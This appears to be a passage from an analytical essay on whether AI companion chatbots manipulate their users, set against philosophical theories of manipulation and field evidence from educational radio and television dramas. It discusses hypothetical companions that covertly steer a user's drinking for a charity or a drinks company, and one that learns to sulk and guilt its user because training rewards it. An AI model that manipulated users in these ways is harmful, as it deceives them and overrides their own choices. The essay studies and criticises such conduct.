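According to Noggle's 1996 account, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without good reason. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential account of manipulation, but goes on to criticise it.

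Supporters of this account disagree about how to judge what counts as faulty. Noggle used the manipulator's own standard. By that standard, Janice's father is not manipulating her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel terrible. Others apply an objective standard, on which her guilt is excessive whatever he thinks. The same choice arises for a drinks company whose staff honestly believe their beer is the best thing in Sam's life.

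Nagging is a harder case because it involves no trick. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times has not told her parents anything false. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader theory that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Pressure induces the mistake of acting against one's better judgement, as when the parents know they should refuse but buy the phone anyway. This may be true of some parents, but others will sensibly decide that peace at home is worth the money.

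The calorie articles are awkward for this account too, because they were accurate and improved the reader's beliefs. A defender could reply that the reader still had one false belief, that her friends had posted the articles for no special reason. But that reply explains the manipulation by what the friends concealed, which brings the trickery account much closer to the hidden-influence account.

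### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. He first called this "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later preferred "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

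The test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The designers are not manipulating users if they chose the reminders because these show people why a quiet minute is worth having, but they are manipulating them if they would have sent anything that kept people using the app.

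The account handles open manipulation well. Janice's father counts as manipulative if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her anything about New York. So does the salesman even though the buyer sees through him. Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but she still begins to have doubts about not having children.

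The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it counts much of ordinary life as manipulation, including much of retail and most dealings with toddlers. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition. The reply is consistent, but it means Sam learns little from hearing that his companion is manipulative. He would probably learn more by asking how the operator chose its methods.

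### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers mostly wrote these definitions with human manipulators in mind, though some developers' definitions now borrow from them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for features of an AI system that engineers might be able to measure.

They start by saying that a system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. If the drinks company trains Sam's companion on his beer purchases, any scene that sells more beer raises the reward, even if the instructions never mention beer. A system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but one that plans over many steps might, and Sam's companion can talk to him every evening for a year.

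A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about consciousness. One test they discuss, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited. Sam's companion could have told a different story, can find out tomorrow which beer he bought, and earns a reward for the right answer. Foresight is harder to establish because doing so may require looking inside the model.

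Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can't simply ask people whether the chatbot tried to influence them, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Harm means that the person would have been better off without the system's action. Measuring it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and Sam's drinking last year is a poor guide to that because people's habits change anyway.

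Carroll and colleagues do not combine these features into a definition. A system may never act on an incentive, and even useful manipulation may do some harm by overriding a person's deliberation. They note that an earlier definition for language models, based partly on whether deliberation is bypassed, might wrongly count a story that plays on emotions as harmful. Any rule for entertaining companions would have to avoid the same mistake.

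### Four versions of Sam's serial

None of these writers discusses Sam, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | A: Sam's own aim | B: charity, open | C: charity, hidden | D: drinks company, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on whether Sam cuts down for good reasons | Manipulation |
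| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2016) | Slight, if the story makes him think | Slight, if the story makes him think | Greater, since he cannot reflect on the aim | Greatest |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Only if silence plants a false belief | Manipulation, unless the company believes its own message |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on how the companion picks scenes | Depends on how the companion picks scenes | Depends on how the companion picks scenes | Almost certainly manipulation |
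| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | Possible incentive and intent, little covertness | Possible incentive and intent, little covertness | Possible incentive and intent, high covertness, perhaps no harm to health | Possible incentive and intent, high covertness, likely harm |

Nearly everyone condemns D. The accounts split over C because some concern what Sam ends up thinking, while others concern how he came to think it. Sam himself said that he sleeps badly after a third beer, so when Col lies awake at four in the morning, the episode reminds Sam of something true and relevant. A trickery theorist may find nothing wrong with his beliefs. Susser and colleagues would object that somebody arranged for him to have that thought for their own purposes, and that he had no chance to take this into account.

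Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that troubles people and asking whether it is a problem. That seems right for C. Sam does not know the charity is involved, so he cannot argue with it, discount what it tells him or refuse to take part. He could reasonably complain about that even if philosophers decided not to call it manipulation.

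The table makes B look safer than it is. Suppose the charity has told Sam everything, and one evening he opens a third beer. The companion says it feels let down and won't tell him how the episode ends. This resembles a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. They count that as manipulation, even though the patient knows what the doctor wants.

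On the hidden-influence account, the companion's sulk is not manipulation as long as Sam understands what is going on. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the system would have used any tactic that worked. A trickery objection is that the companion may be inviting Sam to feel guilty about hurting feelings it does not have. In *All too human?*, Henry Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems have conscious mental states. He distinguishes users who treat a companion's emotions as make-believe from those who sincerely believe in them, and he reads many users' reports as sincere. The sulk may only amuse Sam if he is playing along, as he would with a video game character, but if he believes he has hurt someone, telling him about the charity's agenda does not relieve the pressure.

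### Can a machine manipulate anyone?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence. Version D easily meets this requirement because the drinks company has that intention and the companion carries it out. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that a system's intention to manipulate can derive from its designer's, though this is more complicated when the system acts autonomously.

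Suppose the charity asks only for a companion that helps people drink less, and rewards it in training when users report fewer drinks. The companion starts sulking because this earns it more reward, which nobody at the charity expected. If manipulation requires a human-like intention and the companion has none, then nobody has manipulated Sam, which is hard to accept from his point of view.

Human cases suggest that manipulation does not require a conscious plan. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems fair to call this manipulative even though Joan has no conscious plan to produce guilt. If people can manipulate without a conscious plan, a machine's lack of one does not by itself show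 that it isn't manipulative.

Philosophers have other ways to include machines. Some say technology manipulates only in a looser sense. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* replaces intention with the requirement that the influence not be accidental, meaning that it can be explained by what the system optimises for. The companion's sulking meets this requirement, because the companion sulks as a result of sulking having lowered the number of drinks in training.

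Klenk once doubted whether machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, arguing that most of them could not even understand causes. He wrote that before the current generation of chatbots, and it is now outdated. A good model today can explain the reasons for drinking less about as clearly as a doctor can. It is still uncertain whether training has led the model to choose a scene because the scene contains a good reason or simply because it is effective at influencing the user.

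The operator is still responsible in all of these cases. A charity that sets a target, watches the number of drinks fall and never reads the conversations is reckless in Baron's sense. It has manipulated Sam through its companion whether or not the companion also counts as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers stay responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictably those systems behave. They attribute intent to a system in order to tell a systematic pattern from a fluke, which helps in finding the problem.

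### Good outcomes and later approval

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On a common view, the interrogator still has a moral reason not to manipulate her, but the lives saved outweigh it. Getting the answer honestly would have been better if that had been possible.

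The charity in version C is in a weaker position than the interrogator because it has an honest method available. It could turn C into B with one sentence telling Sam what it wants. Its best defence would be that telling him ruins the effect, but it matters why. Sam might find a story less absorbing once he knows it has a lesson, which would be a pity. Or he might consider the charity's aim and decide that he likes his evenings as they are, in which case the secrecy only helps the charity overrule him.

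Someone could still object even when Sam ends up sleeping better. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment, even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants it to reflect his own taste. He feels this even more strongly about which career to follow and how to live. Renzo makes a related point about manipulating people towards goals they already have, writing that even then "I am still imposing my end on you."

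*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) also objects to manipulation on grounds of welfare, because manipulators replace people's own choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about those people's lives. The argument works well against a broadcaster that has never met its viewers. It is less convincing against a companion that has listened to Sam for months and may remember things about his drinking that he has forgotten. But the charity fixed its aim before it knew anything about him. Perhaps his second beer is what gets him to ring his sister. The companion could use everything it learns to make the serial more effective without anybody asking whether he in particular should drink less.

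Approval after the event has a weakness, already noted for educational dramas, because successful persuasion changes the person asked to judge it. Approving of the result is also different from approving of the method. Sam could be delighted with his sleep but furious to learn who had arranged it. If he heard the whole story and still approved of the method, that would be good evidence that the charity had not wronged him badly, but it would not be permission, because he never had a chance to say no.

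Earlier approval has more authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, which seems to support her autonomy more than it undermines it. Version A is a milder case of this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a person wants now from what they want to want, as with a smoker who would like both a cigarette and to quit. By asking for help, Sam gave his companion some authority to disappoint him on a bad evening. But he must be able to take it back, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

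### What friendship adds

Friends often influence each other and rarely announce it. Someone worried about Sam might order a lemonade in the hope that he will do the same, and nobody would expect her to declare her agenda. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is the way people encourage someone to fall in love with them.

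Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Those terms vary, which helps to explain why people tolerate manipulation in some relationships but not in others. A car buyer expects flattery from a salesman and allows for it. The same flattery from a friend secretly on commission would be a betrayal, even if the car was fine.

People trust a friend's influence largely because they think the friend wants what is good for them, so they check it less than they would an advertisement. In the terms of Susser and colleagues, a friend's goodwill is an assumption people can usually rely on, so a hidden sponsor conceals more when it speaks through a friend. An operator that has encouraged Sam to see its companion as a friend therefore owes him more disclosure than a broadcaster owes its audience.

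Users can be betrayed through a companion chatbot even if it is not really a friend. Nearly a third of the companion users in Elon University's survey consider their chatbot a friend. The operator gains from that trust whatever the chatbot really is, and it can hardly call users foolish for treating the product as a friend when it invited them to.

An operator also has little claim to the freedom that real friends enjoy. Sam's friend knows him, would be sorry to lose him and has to listen when he tells her to mind her own business. The charity may have ten thousand users and the same plan for all of them. Shevlin reports that when the companion app Replika temporarily suspended its erotic role-play in early 2023, one user complained that "they took away my best friend". The user's relationship was with the character, but the company decided what the character could do.

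This makes version C more serious in a companion than in a television serial. Sam might well forgive a worried friend who had secretly steered him away from drink. The companion also appears to worry about him, but an organisation he has never heard of chose which concerns it expresses. In version D, the companion is like a friend who earns a commission for influencing him.

### What the arguments leave to evidence

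Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that the claim that manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy has to be tested, because it cannot be shown by definition alone. Several judgements about Sam also depend on facts that philosophers cannot supply.

It matters how much serials like his change what people do, if at all. A secret agenda that changes nobody's behavior is still disrespectful, but it is less urgent than one that sells a lot of beer. If people examine a claim less carefully when a character they like makes it, then the argument from friendship applies to more than a few lonely users. If they usually notice a hidden aim without help, concealment is less of a threat than Susser and colleagues suppose.

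The charity's excuse for secrecy depends on whether telling people about an agenda weakens the agenda's effect, and whether people understand and remember what they were told. The case against a careless operator would be stronger if companions trained only to produce a result learned to use guilt and sulking without being taught to.

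## Field evaluations of educational dramas

Radio and television dramas provide the closest evidence on how much a serial like Sam's could change his behavior. Researchers have evaluated dozens of educational dramas in the field, meaning in or near the places where people would ordinarily hear or watch them. The evaluations vary widely in quality, and the largest reported effects tend to come from the weakest study designs.

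### Counting the people who say they changed

In 1994, the first year of the South African health drama *Soul City*, more than a million black South African adults reported changing their high-risk behaviour because of its characters, according to Singhal and Rogers. An estimated 36 million people in five northern Indian states watched *Jasoos Vijay*, a detective series about HIV, and 5.6 million of them reported a positive change in their sexual behaviour within four months. Singhal and Rogers put the cost at five US cents per change.

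These are counts of people who said they had changed. People who have just heard a famous actor recommend condoms know what the interviewer hopes to hear, and some may say it even if it isn't true. Even honest people may not know why they changed. A man might have given up his girlfriends because a cousin died of AIDS, but credit the serial because the interviewer asked about it.

Measuring behaviour before and after the broadcasts avoids asking people for their reasons, but it cannot separate the drama's effect from that of anything else that happened in between. In South Africa, the Soul City organisation also ran a daily radio drama and gave out 2.25 million booklets in a typical year, so its television series was only part of the campaign. In India, a reality show about HIV ran in the same five states at about the same time as *Jasoos Vijay*. By a separate estimate, 12% of the reality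 show's viewers reported a change, at a cost of 13 cents each. Anyone who watched both programmes could be counted in both totals.

Another common method compares listeners with non-listeners. In Ethiopia, men who followed two radio serials were four times as likely as other men to get an HIV test, and women who followed them were three times as likely as other women, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Smart Soaps*. But people choose what they listen to. A man who owns a radio, lives near a clinic and worries about his health is more likely both to follow a health drama and to get tested, so there would be a gap even if the drama had taught him nothing. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but not for worries they did not measure.

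Evaluators can't easily tell even who listened to a drama. To help them check, the makers of *Apwe Plezi*, a radio serial about family planning in St Lucia, invented a condom brand called Catapult and mentioned it in the drama. The name was recognised by 28% of people who said they had listened and 13% of those who said they had not. Singhal and Rogers take the first figure as confirmation that people had really listened and the second as a sign that listeners had talked to others. That is reasonable, but 72% of those who said they had listened did not recognise the name. They may have missed those episodes or forgotten the name, and some may not have listened at all.

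### The region that did not get the serial

The Tanzanian radio serial *Twende na Wakati* (Let's Go with the Times), which promoted family planning and HIV prevention, had a much better evaluation. Radio Tanzania began broadcasting it on seven transmitters in 1993. By agreement with the researchers, an eighth transmitter, in the Dodoma region, broadcast other programmes until 1995 and then carried the missed episodes. If the serial worked, people elsewhere should have changed more than people in Dodoma during the first two years, and Dodoma should then have caught up.

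The researchers surveyed about 2,750 households a year for five years and collected health clinic records, according to The Communication Initiative's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning*. The table gives some of the changes reported in the researchers' main paper, as cited by GiveWell (2012), an American organisation that looks for cost-effective charities.

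| Measure | Areas with the serial, 1993–95 | Dodoma without it, 1993–95 | Dodoma with it, 1995–97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can name a family planning method | +7 points | +7 points | +7 points |
| Believe they can determine their family size | +11 points | +6 points | +19 points |
| Ideal number of children | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ideal age for a woman to marry | +0.9 years | +0.1 years | +0.2 years |
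| Approve of family planning | +3 points | −6 points | +5 points |
| Married women using family planning | +10 points | −11 points | +16 points |
| Married women currently pregnant | −3 points | +1 point | −7 points |

The first and third rows show why a comparison group is useful. In a simple before-and-after study, the serial would have appeared to teach 7% of people about contraception and to make people want smaller families, but the same changes happened in Dodoma without it.

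Contraceptive use rose by 10 percentage points where the serial aired and fell by 11 in Dodoma, a striking difference of 21 points between the two changes. But more than half of that difference comes from the fall in Dodoma, which the serial can't have caused because it did not air there. The cause of the fall isn't clear, since family planning services were becoming more widely available in Dodoma. The fall may be partly due to chance differences in who answered the survey each year. The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data* gives different figures, apparently from another version of the same research. Use rose from 25% to 33% where the serial aired and fell from 51% to 46% in Dodoma, so the changes differ by 13 points.

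The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who answer yes. The standard deviation here is a little under 0.5, so the effect is about 0.3 SD using the smaller figure and 0.45 SD using the larger one. Either would be a big effect for a radio programme.

GiveWell judged the study to be "only weak evidence" that the serial had caused the changes. The researchers had picked Dodoma because its transmitter was the only one that broadcast its own programmes for part of the day, rather than at random. People there were better off to begin with, and more of them had electricity, radios and access to contraception. Two similar radio programmes were also on the air in both areas. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, but no adjustment can make up for having only one comparison region. Anything peculiar to Dodoma in those two years,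 such as a poor harvest or a badly run clinic programme, would look like an effect of the serial.

The clinic records are more persuasive than the surveys because they don't depend on what people told an interviewer. Before the serial, the average number of contraceptive users per clinic was growing at similar rates in the two areas, by about 0.7 a month where the serial would air first and 0.5 in Dodoma. Once it began, growth rose to 1.6 there and barely changed in Dodoma, at 0.6. When Dodoma got the serial in 1995, its growth doubled to 1.2, while user numbers elsewhere levelled off. Any other explanation would have to account for both changes and their timing, so the serial probably did bring people to clinics, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

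Listeners' own accounts seem to have overstated the serial's effect on HIV prevention. In 1995, 82% of listeners said they had adopted a way of preventing HIV because of the serial. According to The Communication Initiative, about 53% of people in the broadcast area had listened at least once, so those who said they had changed would make up around 43% of the area's population. The organisation's *Entertainment-Education and HIV/AIDS Prevention* reports that, after allowing for other national campaigns, researchers put the serial's direct effect at 16% of people in 1996 and 12% in 1997. The years do not match exactly, but the effect seems to have looked roughly three times as large in the listeners' accounts. Even the lower estimate relies on self-reported sexual behaviour. Most of those who had changed said they had reduced their number of partners, and only about 15% had started using condoms.

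Listeners knew more about HIV than non-listeners, but the gap did not widen between 1994 and 1997. If the serial changed behaviour, it apparently did so without teaching listeners many new facts.

### What the comparison cost Dodoma

About three million people lived in the region that went without the serial. Singhal and Rogers acknowledge that, during those two years, some of them may have had unwanted pregnancies or caught HIV when the broadcasts could have prevented it. They suggest using an interrupted time series instead, in which researchers track the same place over a long period and look for a change when the programme starts. Nobody has to miss the programme, but the result will also reflect anything else that starts at the same time.

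The blackout is harder to defend than a medical trial that withholds a new medicine from half its patients. Sincere doubt about whether the medicine works justifies such a trial, and the same defence could be made of the blackout, since Dodoma would have lost nothing if the serial had been useless or harmful. But patients normally agree to take part in a trial, whereas the Ministry of Health, the broadcaster and an American university made the agreement about Dodoma. The people behind the serial also had few doubts about it. The blackout makes most sense as a way of convincing other people, but it deprived three million people of the broadcasts and still gave the study only one comparison region. A random draw among many small areas would have produced stronger evidence while depriving fewer people.

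Dodoma's radio carried competing health programmes, so people there still got some of the advice. That made the experiment less ethically troubling but also weakened it.

### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets the drama. With enough people or villages, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Researchers often give the comparison group a different drama, so that both groups get an outing and an entertaining story. This also answers much of the objection to Dodoma, because everyone receives something.

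The best-known trial, described in Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), took place in Rwanda a decade after the 1994 genocide. It tested *Musekeweya* (New Dawn), a radio serial about two feuding communities, with lessons about prejudice, violence and recovery from trauma. For a year, groups of neighbours in about a dozen communities gathered each month to hear either *Musekeweya* or a drama about health. By the end, the *Musekeweya* listeners had different ideas about what people around them did and approved of, for example on marriage between groups and on speaking up when they disagreed. Their own beliefs had hardly changed, and many kept their earlier views on the causes of violence despite the serial's emphasis on the subject.

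Paluck also devised a clever test of behaviour that participants did not know they were taking. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and a set of the recorded episodes to share. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to hand them to a local official. Groups that had followed *Musekeweya* argued more about what to do with them and were more likely to look after them collectively, which is roughly what the serial recommended. With so few communities, though, one or two unusual groups could have strongly affected the results.

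A larger trial in Uganda had a similar result. *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020) describes film showings in 112 rural villages, which more than 10,000 people attended. In randomly chosen villages, the intermissions included short dramas in which neighbours or relatives learn of a husband's violence and have to decide whether to speak up. Several months later, people in those villages were no less likely than people in the other villages to say that violence against a wife could be justified. But they were considerably more willing to report it to the authorities, and fewer women said they had experienced violence. The last result is self-reported, and a campaign about violence could make women more or less willing to mention it.

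These two trials are the main support for the idea that dramas can change what people do, or what they think others expect, without changing their private opinions. The idea is plausible. For example, a Ugandan woman may always have thought that beatings were wrong but kept quiet because she expected people to call her a gossip. A drama could lead her to speak up by giving her reason to expect a better reception, even if her opinion about violence stayed the same.

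Other trials have found changes in private attitudes as well. *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green, 2023) reports a trial of a two-hour radio drama in rural Tanzania. The researchers interviewed 1,200 villagers, invited them to a presentation, and randomly chose which villages would hear the drama about forced marriage. Two weeks later, both attitudes and perceived norms had shifted substantially. After a further 15 months the effects were smaller, though some of the change in attitudes to forced marriage remained. The researchers reached at least 95% of their respondents each time, so dropout can explain very little of these results.

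Only 83% of the invited villagers attended. Comparing everyone the researchers invited, including those who stayed at home, gives the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not the person received it. If that effect were 0.10 SD, the effect on those who attended would be 0.10 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.12 SD, assuming the drama did nothing for the people who missed it. The intent-to-treat effect is more useful for a charity deciding whether to offer a companion to ten thousand people, because some of them will try it once and never open it again.

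The most convincing evidence on health comes from a trial in Nigeria of *MTV Shuga*, a glossy television drama about young people, sex and HIV. The trial covered 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations in the south of the country, according to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*. Some watched *Shuga* and others watched a series with no educational aim. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019) report in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* that eight months later the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV, had better attitudes towards it and were twice as likely to get tested. Among women, chlamydia infections fell by more than half. Because laboratory tests measured infection, this result is much harder to dismiss than self-reported changes, which may reflect what viewers think researchers want to hear.

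"Twice as likely" is hard to compare with other results because the effect size depends on the starting rate. A rise from 3% to 6% is about 0.18 SD, while one from 30% to 60% is about 0.65 SD.

The Nigerian researchers also tried to isolate the influence of norms. They told some viewers what other young people thought about the issues in the series, and let some watch with friends. Neither made a significant difference. Information seems to have influenced these viewers more than any wish to fit in, which is nearly the opposite of the Rwandan result.

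Eric Arias's *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019) describes an experiment in a rural Mexican community with a radio drama against domestic violence. Some people received the drama privately, to play at home, while others heard it knowing that their neighbours were hearing it too. Shared listening made people less accepting of violence, but Arias found no sign that private listening changed anything. If that held generally, a serial for one listener would have much less influence on norms than a shared drama, because Sam has no reason to think that anyone else on his street knows about Dot and her morning swim. But this was one small community, and drinking alone at home depends less on what the neighbours expect than many of the behaviours that educational dramas address.

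### The average effect

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The largest recent one on dramas, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers 77 randomized comparisons of radio, television and film stories, with 24,380 participants. In 63 of these comparisons, the control group received either no message or an unrelated one. Those 63 produced the following averages.

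| Outcome | Average effect in SD | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| All outcomes together | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |

The confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the data are also consistent with no average effect.

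On average, the dramas changed attitudes and beliefs but barely changed perceived norms, the reverse of the pattern in Rwanda and Uganda. This doesn't refute the two trials, since only eight studies measured norms and their average is very imprecise. But it would be a mistake to assume that educational dramas generally change norms and not beliefs. That happened in some places, on subjects where people had good reason to keep their opinions to themselves.

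The average effect on behaviour would be about one drink a week for people like Sam, whose weekly drinking has a standard deviation of 5 drinks. That estimate is probably too optimistic because it combines very different kinds of study. Across all outcomes, the average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.28 SD in online ones, but only 0.11 SD in field experiments, or about half a drink. The interval for field experiments runs from −0.08 to 0.30 SD, so those experiments alone don't rule out zero effect. People at home can miss the important scene while cooking dinner, whereas people in a laboratory sit and watch what the researcher shows them. Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same drama had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions.

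It isn't clear which setting a companion resembles more. Sam is at home and can put his phone down, which is like the field. But he has to pay some attention to reply, and the companion can detect when he stops.

The effects last for a while. The average effect was 0.27 SD in studies that measured outcomes immediately and 0.20 SD in those that waited between a week and two years, which is not a significant difference. But these averages come from different studies, and when researchers followed the same people over time, the effect almost always shrank, as in the Tanzanian trial on forced marriage. Unlike the dramas in these trials, an AI companion could renew its effect every evening.

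Rahmani and colleagues also compared dramas designed to teach a lesson with ordinary entertainment, including dystopian films that might make radical politics more attractive and television scenes of drinking that might lead viewers to drink. The average effects were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.24 SD. This gives some support to the dramatists' claim that no entertainment is neutral. It also suggests that the technique works no better for good causes, since the drinks company in version D could apparently expect about as much from a story as the charity. The comparison is rough, because researchers mostly tested the educational dramas in the field and the ordinary entertainment in laboratories.

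Older meta-analyses give similar numbers. Shen and Han (2014) combined 22 studies of entertainment-education about health and found an average correlation of r = 0.12. With groups of equal size, the conversion is

effect in SD = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

which gives about 0.24 SD, the same as the overall average from 2025. Orozco-Olvera, Shen and Cluver (2019) looked only at dramas promoting safer sex among young people, and found 10 studies with 23,476 participants. The effect on knowledge was large, at 0.67 SD. Effects on behaviour were much smaller, at 0.17 SD for having fewer partners and 0.08 SD for avoiding unprotected sex, although testing and treatment for infections reached 0.29 SD. They found no average effect on attitudes. Teaching people about condoms is evidently a good deal easier than getting them to use one.

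### Missing failures

All these averages would be too high if researchers and journals tended to publish successes and not failures, a tendency called publication bias. It can usually be detected by comparing small studies with large ones. A small study produces a statistically significant result only if its estimated effect is large, so when journals favour significant results, the small studies they publish show bigger effects than the large ones. Rahmani and colleagues looked for this pattern and found essentially no relation between the size of a study and the size of its effect.

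That is reassuring, but the test would miss failed studies that go unpublished regardless of their size, for example because a funder prefers not to publicise them. It also cannot correct for choices about how to count effects. When it was unclear which direction a story ought to push people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. Random noise in those cases always counts as a positive effect, which will have raised the average somewhat, depending on how many such cases there were.

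Another review, *Entertainment Media and Gender Norm Transformation Interventions for Young Women and Girls* (2025), covers 24 media projects in sub-Saharan Africa, nine of which had randomized trials. All fifteen projects that measured norms reported at least emerging evidence of success. All eighteen that measured behaviour reported some evidence of success, though two had mixed results. These results give more reason for suspicion, because real projects fail more often than that. The review included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, and its definition of entertainment was broad enough to include a campaign in Burkina Faso that aired 90-second radio spots ten times a day. It also counted shared attitudes as evidence of norms, which helps explain why its findings on norms are so much more positive than the average of 0.06 SD.

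It is reasonable to expect a good educational drama to change behaviour by 0.1 to 0.2 SD outside the laboratory, though some do much better and many have no effect. Rahmani and colleagues note that stories mostly influence people on the particular issue in the plot and rarely shift their broader values. A hotel serial might get Sam to skip his third beer, but it is unlikely to change what he values in general.

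### Did the audience know, and did they mind?

Evaluators have studied whether dramas work far more than whether audiences know their purpose. Evaluations of *Twende na Wakati* are a partial exception. The Communication Initiative reports that in four annual surveys, 70% to 85% of listeners called the drama "very educational" and 64% to 77% called it "very entertaining". Most also said they had learned about family planning from it. The lesson was hard to miss because each episode ended with a 30-second epilogue that explained it.

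As with *Hum Log*, any effects the serial had were on an audience that mostly knew it was being taught. Nobody broadcast a version without the epilogue for comparison, so this openness may have weakened those effects.

Listeners could find the serial educational without knowing that it supported a government policy, adopted in 1992, of bringing the country's natural population growth below 2% a year by 2010. Some might have thought this was a good reason to make the serial, while others might have found it insulting.

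The results from these trials and meta-analyses include no measure of whether audiences thought the persuasion was fair. Rahmani and colleagues sorted their findings into attitudes, beliefs, intentions, behaviour, norms and priorities, and left out measures of whether people enjoyed the story. An evaluator can therefore report a complete success even if the audience would have been angry to learn who had paid for the programme. In Uganda, interviewers visited many of the villagers months after the film screenings to ask about violence, reporting and marriage. They could easily have also asked whether people who had come to see a film minded being shown a lesson during the intermission.

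## Laboratory studies of how characters and companions gain influence

A field trial can show that a drama changed people's behaviour without showing how. The young Nigerians who watched *MTV Shuga* may have gone for HIV tests because they had learned something, because they admired a character, or because they were enjoying the series too much to argue with it. Which explanation is right matters ethically, since a story that informs people is easier to defend than one that keeps them from thinking of objections. It also affects how far the evidence on soap operas applies to AI companions, which may gain influence in some other way.

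### How a story may lower resistance

Suppose a doctor tells Sam that his third beer is ruining his sleep. Sam may counterargue, which means thinking of reasons why the doctor is wrong, such as an uncle who drank every night and slept well. He may also feel reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose, and open another beer because the doctor told him not to. In both cases he is using persuasion knowledge, the ability to recognise and cope with attempts at persuasion. He knows that doctors want people to drink less, so he is prepared for the advice.

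In 2002 the communication scholars Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed an explanation of how stories overcome such defences. As McClaran (2022) describes it in *Persuading Through Fictional Television*, their model starts with transportation, or absorption in a story. Absorbed viewers have less attention left for arguing with the lesson, and less desire to, because it would spoil their fun. Viewers may also identify with a character and briefly share that character's thoughts and feelings. If Sam is wondering whether the hotel's guests will get their deposits back, he is unlikely to dispute what beer does to Col's sleep.

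Emily Moyer-Gusé developed the idea in 2008 and gave more attention to reactance. People who like a character, or feel similar to one, come to trust them and feel less pushed around. Dot, for example, never tells Sam to do anything; she comes back from her swim in a good mood. An audience that hasn't noticed the story's purpose also has no reason to use its persuasion knowledge.

If Slater and Rouner's theory is right, viewers' enjoyment of an educational drama overcomes their disagreement as well as their boredom. Overcoming disagreement is much harder for the drama's makers to justify.

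Research on ordinary persuasion suggests that changes of mind last longest when people have thought hard about the arguments. If stories persuade by keeping people from thinking hard, their effects should fade sooner than those of a leaflet. But people may go on thinking about a good story for days, which would make its effects last longer.

### Looking for the mechanism

The theory assumes that people neither expect nor want persuasion in programmes they watch for fun. Researchers had rarely checked this, so McClaran interviewed viewers and then surveyed 593 people about ten genres of television. Viewers had definite expectations about which kinds of programme are likely to contain a lesson, and these expectations predicted how willing they thought they would be to accept one. So people seem to use at least some persuasion knowledge even when they watch for entertainment.

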